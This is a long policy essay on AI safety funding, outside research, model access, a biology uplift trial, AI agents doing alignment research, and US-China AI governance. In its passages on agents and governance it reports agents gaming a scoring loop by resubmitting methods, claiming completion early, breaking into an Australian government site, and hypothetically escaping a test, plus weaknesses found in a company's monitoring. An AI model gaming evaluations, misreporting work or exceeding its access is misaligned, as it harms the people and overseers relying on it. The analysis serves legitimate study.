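A fast funder can respond to a new danger before a public programme has opened for applications. But Coefficient Giving usually finds recipients through its own research, so it may miss a good team it has never heard of. Fast funders also require fewer approvals, which leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake. It makes sense to have both kinds of funder, with private money for urgent or unusual projects and public competitions for groups without connections.

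### Protecting recipients and checking results

Grant recipients need enough security to publish a result their funder dislikes. A three-year grant gives them more security than three one-year grants, because they don't have to please the funder every year. Having several funders gives them even more. Resolution, for example, currently has only one funder, Coefficient Giving, but hopes to find others once it has results.

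Public funders also have to protect taxpayers' money. AISI's Challenge Fund normally pays each month in arrears, after the recipient reports on its milestones. This limits the loss if a project fails, but a small charity must cover salaries until the payment arrives, and some good charities can't. AISI can make an exception and pay one instalment early.

It is too soon to judge either example by its research. One early product of the Alignment Project is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a September paper on teaching models good behaviour partway through their training. Coefficient Giving also helped fund it, so neither funder can claim all the credit. Resolution's extra $52 million depends on its growth and needs, not on whether its ideas work. This is reasonable for theoretical research, because breakthroughs are unpredictable, but it means somebody else should review the research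 before Resolution gets another large grant.

Counting activity is easier than measuring its effect. GovAI's research staff grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships. Some of its former trainees now work at AISI or in the US Senate. These are encouraging signs, but a funder also needs to know whether the work changed what a regulator, company or other researcher did. It is best for funders to decide what would count as failure before they make a grant.

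### Research or advocacy

Funders also have to divide their money between finding out what should be done and persuading people to do it. A forum post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), argues that they spend too little on persuasion. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that does such persuasion, and warns readers to discount his views accordingly.

He counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI safety, although elsewhere he applies the figure only to AI governance, which would leave out most technical researchers. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher. He notes that of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. He argues that policymakers need to hear a message several times from different people, but that funders tend to see repetition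 as waste.

His main argument is that companies don't use the safety measures they already know about. Ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit, only partly support this. The best company scored 35%, and a company that copied every best practice in the industry would score 59%. Persuasion could close that gap, but some of the remaining 41 points may require measures that nobody has developed yet.

The post deals with several objections:

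- Dean Ball, a policy analyst, worries that early laws could lock in the wrong approach. The author replies that this matters less than the danger of doing nothing, if the chance of AI taking over is as high as he believes.
- Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, for example by inspiring people to found new AI companies. The author partly agrees, but thinks advocates now have plenty of specific requests.
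- Researchers who become advocates may lose their reputation for neutrality. The author admits that this is a real cost and suggests that different organisations take different roles.
- Political will might rise by itself after a disaster. The author replies that a crisis leads to good laws only if people have prepared for it.

He wrote the post before the attack on Hugging Face became public, and later events support both sides of the last argument. The summer's incidents drew more political attention in a few months than advocates had in years, but preparation also helped, as Australia's quick response showed.

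The right ratio of research to advocacy depends on the problem. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, but US law still doesn't require them to, so advocates could do a lot of good there. Nobody yet knows how often a safe agent may act outside its instructions, so advocates would have little to ask for on that problem. Research also gives advocates better evidence. The author, for example, uses one paper on misbehaving models in all his presentations to policymakers.

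New money may shift safety funding further towards research. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) notes that US law bars OpenAI's foundation from making political donations, and that Anthropic has promised that its new charitable fund won't make any. The foundation and the fund could still pay for briefings that explain the risks to officials.

### When one funder pays most of the watchdogs

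Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of philanthropic AI safety money in 2025, according to the bulletin's figures. It has approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack. It also funds Epoch AI, whose data many people use to judge how fast AI is improving, and is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article comparing the Alignment Project with Open Philanthropy's grants.

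This doesn't show that Coefficient Giving influences what any of them publish. But a funder can shape a field without giving orders, because it tends to choose people who share its view of what matters, and recipients may avoid projects that could offend it. Suppose five watchdogs each have a 20% chance of overlooking a danger. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% if their judgements are independent, but 20% if they always make the same mistakes. Real organisations will be somewhere in between, and a shared funder can move them closer to 20%.

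Concentrated funding also weakens good advocacy. Policymakers may listen when several groups reach the same conclusion, but an opponent can dismiss the agreement by showing that one donor funds them all. And if that donor changed its priorities, several checks on AI companies could lose funding at once.

A strict limit on one donor's share of a watchdog's budget would be risky, because a watchdog with no other donor would have to shrink. Long grants that the funder can't withdraw over an unwelcome finding are a better first step. Journalists and evaluators should also disclose their main funders in their work, as Transformer did.

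### When donors own AI shares

New donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but many of them own stakes in the AI industry. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes founders and investors who speed up AI development and also pay for work on its dangers.

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) explains that the foundation's board controls OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company, a stake then valued at about $130 billion. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's AI resilience programme, which includes model safety. The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, but in March 2026 it promised to give at least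 $1 billion within a year, for health and the economy as well as safety.

Anthropic's founders may soon give even more. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company was valued at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading. The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Nobody has announced how much of this will go to safety, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

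If a critical report or a strict law reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose $1.3 billion on its stake, more than the minimum it promised to give away in a year. Even a donor with no interest in personal wealth might hesitate to fund such a report, because the loss would leave less money for curing diseases. Donations would also shrink if AI shares fell, as they easily could after a disaster, when the public would most need independent investigators.

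PierreChuzeville's model shows how dependent the field could become on a few donors. In its main scenario, yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, all of it from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. Only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money could be spent well that year, because the field couldn't grow fast enough. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and its 2027 figure looks low beside Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026. But the difficulty of spending so much money well is real, since Coefficient Giving already names its staff's time as the main limit on what it can achieve.

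Donors can reduce their conflict of interest by selling their AI shares early and investing the money elsewhere. They can also let someone else choose who receives their grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its funding, but AISI ran the selection. Researchers who criticise OpenAI can therefore apply for that money without going through OpenAI.

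## Doing research outside the AI companies

A grant doesn't give a researcher a frontier model or the computing power to study one. The AI companies have plenty of both, so outside researchers do best with work that the companies can't do credibly or have no reason to do.

### What outsiders can add

Outside researchers can test claims that a company would like to be true. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. OpenAI benefits if people believe this, but nobody can judge such a claim from an advertisement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention the claim.

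Outsiders can also repeat experiments, which matters because publication is a weak check. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees. The results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. When a company publishes a new safety technique, having someone else try it on a different model is a better check.

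Some useful research has no commercial value, and AI companies have little reason to invent tools for catching AI companies that break the rules. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the technology available, and found that many rules relied on tools that didn't exist. For example, governments wanted companies to declare large training runs but had no way to verify whether a company was running one.

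Universities and non-profits also train people whom public bodies can hire. By one count, more than 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in AI safety in 2026. About seven fellowships for other roles will train only 300 or so, although a regulator also needs managers, lawyers and inspectors.

Much of this training happens outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how safety researchers built their own system of training, funding and publishing, partly because people who expect AI to take off within two years don't want to wait for journals. The system keeps up with new models, but it can give people the same blind spots, as a shared funder can.

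### Access to models

Different research questions need different kinds of access.

| Access | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interface** | Giving the model tasks and recording what it does | The company can change or withdraw the model, so nobody can repeat the experiment |
| **Open weights** | Looking inside the model, retraining it and repeating a test years later | The best open-weight models trail the frontier by some months |
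| **Deeper access** | Testing without safeguards, reading raw reasoning or studying unreleased models | The company decides who gets it and on what terms |

OpenAI and Anthropic both run access programmes for outside researchers, and *After the Award* (2026) lists these programmes in its references. They are voluntary, as is the access that government testers get.

A company can also limit what a model will do. Anthropic restricted the abilities of Fable 5, its strongest model, in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't include it in their study of AI's abilities in that field. The restriction may be a sensible precaution, since a model that speeds up AI research could be dangerous if misused. But it prevents outsiders from checking how far AI research has been automated. Anthropic could lift the restriction for vetted researchers working on secure computers, and Kirgis and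 colleagues were seeking access for later experiments.

### The computing gap

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia. In a survey that year, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, though she gives no source.

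The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, a university that kept the same equipment for three years would fall about 150 times further behind.

Universities don't need to train frontier models to do good safety research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers by researchers with more computing power tended to get more citations. This doesn't show that the computing power made the papers better, since strong teams attract both grants and readers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) looks at leading conferences on language processing and reaches the more cautious conclusion in its title. The aim should be to give researchers enough computing power to study existing models properly, and four GPUs are often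 too few for that.

Several governments lend researchers computing power. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with contributions from other agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run an operations centre that would turn the pilot into a lasting programme. A federal task force had estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That is roughly 0.06% of what the four biggest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

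Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has more than 5,000 GPUs. The EU is adding "AI factories" for researchers and start-ups to its public supercomputers. California's SB 53 created a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, whose report is due by 1 January 2027.

From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the time used. To reach the people who need it most, a new national resource should reserve some computing time for smaller institutions and pay for staff to help them use it.

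### Legal protection for testing

A researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may break the company's terms of use. The company can close the researcher's account, and in the US it might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test models in good faith.

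Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether testing an AI model for deception or racial bias counts as security research. A law could protect anyone who avoids other people's data, reports dangerous flaws to the company first and waits a fixed time before publishing the details. If researchers had to wait until a flaw was repaired, a company could keep it secret by never finishing the repair.

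The EU's Digital Services Act partly solves this problem by letting approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The Commission has classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which should open some of OpenAI's data to these researchers. The data would help answer questions about users, such as whether ChatGPT misleads voters, but the law doesn't give researchers the model itself.

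### A trial in a biology laboratory

Language models beat experts on some written biology tests, but this doesn't show that they can help a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, studied that question in summer 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

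Over eight weeks the participants attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used chemically and biologically unrelated materials, so nobody could combine them into something dangerous. The participants got safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance. The largest hint of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others.

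The trial could have missed a real benefit of AI to novices. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A later analysis of all five tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. That range allows for a modest benefit but probably rules out a very large one for the average novice.

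The money came from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include all three companies), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. This is uncomfortable because the industry benefits from a finding that its models aren't dangerous. But the researchers had registered their main measure in advance, and the people assessing the results didn't know who had used AI, so a funder would have struggled to bias them.

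The bigger problem is that the results are old. Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and companies have since released much stronger models. Repeating the trial would be expensive, because the participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. But companies, insurers and governments all need to know whether the answer has changed, and any of them could pay for a new trial without controlling the results.

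### AI agents as researchers

If AI agents can do safety research themselves, outside researchers may need to change what they work on. Two studies from summer 2026 give very different impressions of how close agents are to doing this.

Kirgis and colleagues, led from Princeton University, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers could judge the agents' work in detail. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credits for using AI models and extra money for GPUs.

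The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas but tested them on small or artificial datasets. When their own AI reviewers objected, they mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their credits unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours early. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the experiments, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, and produced a similarly poor paper.

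Two papers are a small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written the work. The judges were co-authors of the study and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The team disclosed this and published the reviews so that others could disagree. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, paid for the study, and OpenAI provided credits for testing its model.

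The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), came from Anthropic's Fellows Program, and its three authors include an Anthropic employee. The paper names no outside funder, so Anthropic presumably paid for the work. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Teams of five Claude agents proposed ways to retrain a small open-weight model, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the score and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

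The score is the share of the gap between the starting result and a perfect one that a method closes. If a model passes 40% of a test before training and 85% afterwards, training has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75%. The researchers combined several tests using a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. Scores of 90% and 10% combine to 30% instead of 50%.

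For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. The agents' methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on larger models.

But the comparison was unfair to the humans, who had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could try about 150 methods per behaviour. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, a fault that a second attempt might have fixed. Choosing the best-scoring of many attempts also exaggerates how good it is. If 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than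 it was.

Anthropic's summary makes the gap look even bigger. It compares Claude's best methods, which averaged 85% on deception over several runs, with human researchers at 20%. But the 20% is the average of six human proposals, and the same summary puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 65% to 70%. The title of Anthropic's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is also a stronger claim than the paper's title.

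Even so, anyone whose job is to improve scores on existing tests should worry about how little agents cost compared with human researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so a team of five costs $960 for 48 hours, plus the cost of GPUs. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so a single idea could take eight hours and cost $1,200 before anyone tried it.

Human researchers outside companies should therefore spend more time on what the agents lacked: finding dangerous behaviour that nobody measures yet, building tests for it and judging whether a good score means anything. The agents will also need supervision, since Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. AISI warns that when agents optimise for approval, the remaining mistakes tend to be those human reviewers are least likely to notice,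 and that agents built on the same model may all make them.

The study should also help small research groups, because Anthropic has published the code and the experiments need few GPUs. A university with a few thousand dollars could run its own team of agents, as long as companies keep selling outsiders models that can do the work and don't refuse it.

### Working inside or outside a company

People who want to make AI safer disagree about whether to join AI companies. One writer on AI safety guesses that employees are 3 to 100 times more productive than outsiders at reducing the risk from a well-run company's models. Employees know which techniques the company has already tried, see unpublished results, have more computing power and can get changes adopted.

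No measurement supports these numbers, and the range is too wide to guide a decision. 300 outsiders would achieve as much as 100 employees at one end of the range and as much as 3 employees at the other. Part of the employees' advantage also comes from access that companies could share. For example, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring once it had access.

The same writer still wants many people to stay outside. Even honest employees can talk themselves into believing that a model is safe, and outsiders can challenge them in public without risking a salary or shares. Outsiders' research can also help every company, including a careless one whose few safety staff are too busy to invent new methods. And governments may need neutral people to audit companies or verify an agreement between them. Collin Burns's removal from CAISI suggests that even a former employee may be unacceptable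 in that role.

The opposing view is that outsiders have too little influence for their independence to matter. They often don't know how a company trained its model, and the company can ignore their recommendations. An employee in the right meeting can delay a release, whereas a critical paper would appear months too late to do so. But some critics of the companies object to joining them, because a talented safety researcher also improves a company's products and reputation, which helps it race its competitors.

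Joining a careful company is probably the better choice for someone who wants to improve the training of a particular model. But the productivity figures are almost irrelevant to checking whether that company is careful, because an employee's approval of their own employer persuades few people. It is also easier for an outside researcher to join a company than for an employee to leave and be seen as neutral. Governments and funders should therefore pay enough to keep some experienced people outside the companies, even if each of them would get more done inside one.

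### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is meant to assess the research for ministers, who don't have time to read hundreds of papers and work out which ones to trust. Governments commissioned it at the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which Britain's science ministry published in February 2026. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated advisers who comment on drafts.

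The AI report's writers have the final say over its text. Governments approve the UN climate panel's main summary line by line, which gives it more political weight but also lets them weaken sentences they dislike. The AI report avoids this risk, but governments can disown it more easily because they never approved the text.

The report makes no policy recommendations. Where experts disagree, it describes the competing views and the evidence for each, without forcing a compromise. This is honest, but a minister may not know whether half the field holds a view or only a few people do.

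It is hard to show that the report has changed any decision. Its clearest influence may be through the people who write it. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, the first edition's lead writer, also helped lead the group that drafted the EU code of practice's measures for reducing risks from the most capable models, though they might have proposed the same measures without the report. Agreement on the evidence also doesn't guarantee agreement on policy. Less than two weeks after the first full edition appeared in January 2025, the US and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the AI summit in Paris.

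An annual report also goes out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues, citing the 2026 edition, write that too few people had studied whether a model's test scores translate into help in a real laboratory. They published their own trial about two weeks after that edition came out. The report's team has started publishing shorter updates between editions, and a new UN scientific panel may add another source of advice.

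The report would be more useful to researchers if it paired each major disagreement with an experiment that could settle it. For example, experts had argued for years about whether chatbots could help a novice make a virus. A trial with 153 people replaced some of the speculation with a measured range and showed how many more people the next trial will need, though it couldn't settle the question.

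## Governing AI across borders

A country that tests models well and passes and enforces good laws can still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it in another country. Agents can act across borders even more easily. For example, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website.

Governments also hesitate to restrain their own companies if a rival country won't do the same. Companies face similar pressure from their competitors, but a government can punish a company for rushing, while no higher authority can punish the US or China.

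Governments can cooperate in four ways, each harder than the one before.

| Task | What a government gives up | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| **Share test methods** | Some staff time | A network of testing institutes |
| **Share warnings** | The option of hiding an embarrassing incident | The US and China have agreed to, but may not have started |
| **Control the supply of chips** | Sales, and goodwill in the countries that can't buy | Mainly the US, with help from allies that make chips and chip-making machines |
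| **Agree limits that others can verify** | The freedom to go faster, and some secrecy | Nobody |

### Comparing tests and evidence

Suppose two countries test the same agent on hacking tasks, but one gives it a budget ten times as large. One minister hears that the agent fails most of the tasks, and the other hears that it completes them. They may spend months disagreeing about what the model can do, when the test results differed because the budgets did.

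A network of government institutes tries to prevent this. Its founding members, who first met in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK coordinates it, and China isn't a member.

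In the network's second joint exercise, led by Singapore, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI systems that graded the answers both varied between languages, which testing only in English would have missed. The third exercise covered agents that might leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Members concentrated on how to run such tests, because the methods were too immature for the scores to mean much.

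This work is useful, but governments can't use it to decide whether to worry about a model due out next month. Neither published list of participants includes the US, where most of the companies concerned are based. Pairs of countries cooperate faster, as Britain and the US did in their joint assessment of Kimi K3.

Most countries have no testing institute and need someone else to weigh the evidence. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report every year. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss AI. The Dialogue's first two sessions were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI.

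The panel is reasonably independent, but it can't demand access to a model or tell anyone what to do. The two leading AI powers disagree about the UN's role. China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The US voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The panel may therefore help Kenya or Chile choose a policy, but it is unlikely to change US policy.

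### Warning each other

A warning about a runaway agent lets other countries look for the same agent in their own systems. It can also prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents from a Chinese company's test entered the computers of an American power station, officials in Washington would have to decide within hours whether China was attacking them. A warning from the Chinese government that the agents had escaped from a test could help them decide, but only if they believed it.

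The US and China agreed in 2026 to set up a channel for such calls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the US. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also promised another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

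It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue as already established. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was about to meet Xi at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. United Daily News gave a later date, 27 November. But in December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and He didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

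The two countries' armed forces have done better. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that another on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Each group has a defined subject and officials assigned to attend. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could delay it. It is also led by finance and trade officials, who wouldn't be the ones to notice a rogue agent.

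The channel also needs a definition of an incident. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested at a Hong Kong forum that the two sides agree what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report. If they copied California's requirement of a death or injury, the channel would go unused in most incidents like those of summer 2026. The World Internet Conference's study offers a better starting point because its definition includes disruption to critical infrastructure and loss of property, although it leaves out near misses. The study also found clear gaps in how countries exchange information about risks and practise for emergencies together. A joint drill would be a cheap first step and would show whether each side responds when the other calls.

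*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They disagree with Americans who worry that China would benefit from talks and give nothing in return. China would presumably learn the same things about the US, which seems a fair exchange provided that neither side hands over working methods of attack.

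### Controlling the supply of chips

Only governments can forbid exports. Chips are a good target for export controls because they are physical objects, frontier training needs thousands of them, and very few firms can make the best ones. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence, and the Commerce Department can restrict what firms it distrusts can buy by putting them on its Entity List.

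The policy has changed direction repeatedly. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by the company, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. On 19 November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records, which show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both Tencent and Alibaba are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

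None of these chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent says Chinese customers placed few orders because China is trying to build its own chips. Although American officials had approved the sales, the chips stayed out of China partly because of others' decisions.

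If the 150,000 chips approved for Tencent were all H200s, together they could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. This rough estimate assumes that an H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of that, which gives 6 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second across all the chips. Training a good model takes much more than chips, but with this many, a shortage of computing power wouldn't be the main obstacle.

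The controls also had a gap because export law traditionally covers moving chips across a border. A Chinese developer could rent time on restricted chips in Malaysia, for example, and send only data across the border. On 16 November 2026, four years after the first controls, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies with headquarters in the US. Chinese developers may now look for data centres in other countries, so the department will have to keep checking who the real customers are.

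Its record on this is poor. A New York Times investigation cited by Lau and colleagues found that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. The department says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family influenced his decisions, but nobody has shown that they did.

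The US government has the authority to control chips, but it is weaker on the other three conditions. It doesn't always know where the chips end up, it has taken years to close a gap in its controls, and the largest seller has had easy access to the officials who decide. Diplomacy also influences those officials. When asked about divisions in his administration over China policy, Trump said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

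The case for controls is that they allow more time to be careful. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts a year. If controls stretched the lead to nine months, it would last a year and a half. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, since Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy.

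A longer American lead over China in AI makes nobody safer unless American companies use it to slow down. Many people who want stricter controls say this is their plan. But Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how big a lead would be enough. Qian argues that fear of China depends more on perceptions than on measurements, which have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year. If so, a nine-month lead will feel as fragile as a six-month one.

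Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, though Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind. And they invite retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China can restrict exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals that American industry needs.

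On balance, controls on the best chips are worth keeping, because frontier training depends on those chips and no other measure slows a foreign company that refuses to cooperate. But the government should say in advance how it will use the time the controls gain. Trump, however, has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That rule is easy to state, but it depends on a chip's age rather than on what someone could train with it.

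### Three positions on a binding agreement

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should prepare now for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. They want both an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop this development everywhere, and a Halt, meaning the decision to use it. They think that AI smarter than people would probably escape human control and cause our extinction. A government that doesn't share this view could still want an Off Switch, since the monitoring involved would also help against terrorists or a reckless company.

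They concede that a Halt would be difficult to put in place, would delay AI's benefits and isn't a complete strategy, because the world would still have to learn how to build such systems safely. They rate the risk of it locking in bad values or a bad regime as medium. That risk deserves more attention than the other drawbacks. The US has already switched off one company's models without publishing its reasons, and the power to switch off models internationally would be more tempting to misuse.

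Others think only narrow agreements are achievable. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This topic is promising because each government could apply these duties to its own companies without having to slow down.

The narrowest agreement so far concerns weapons. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Neither government has explained what counts as involvement or how anyone would check compliance. Some warships already have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. An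 agreement covering "any" military decision would forbid automatic fire, but one covering only major operations would allow it.

The third group rejects limits because the other side might not keep them. In America this argument is mostly about China. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI strategy, gave a Chinese version, saying that "development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke added that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Officials in each country can then cite the other's refusal as a reason not to accept limits first.

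### What verification would take

An agreement needs a way to detect violations that doesn't rely on trust. To enforce a limit on large training runs, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they are used for. The number of chips is easiest to establish because a few manufacturers hold the production records, though this gets harder as China builds its own chip industry. Inspectors could confirm the chips' locations by visiting declared data centres. Their use is hardest to check, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and companies don't want foreign inspectors to read their code.

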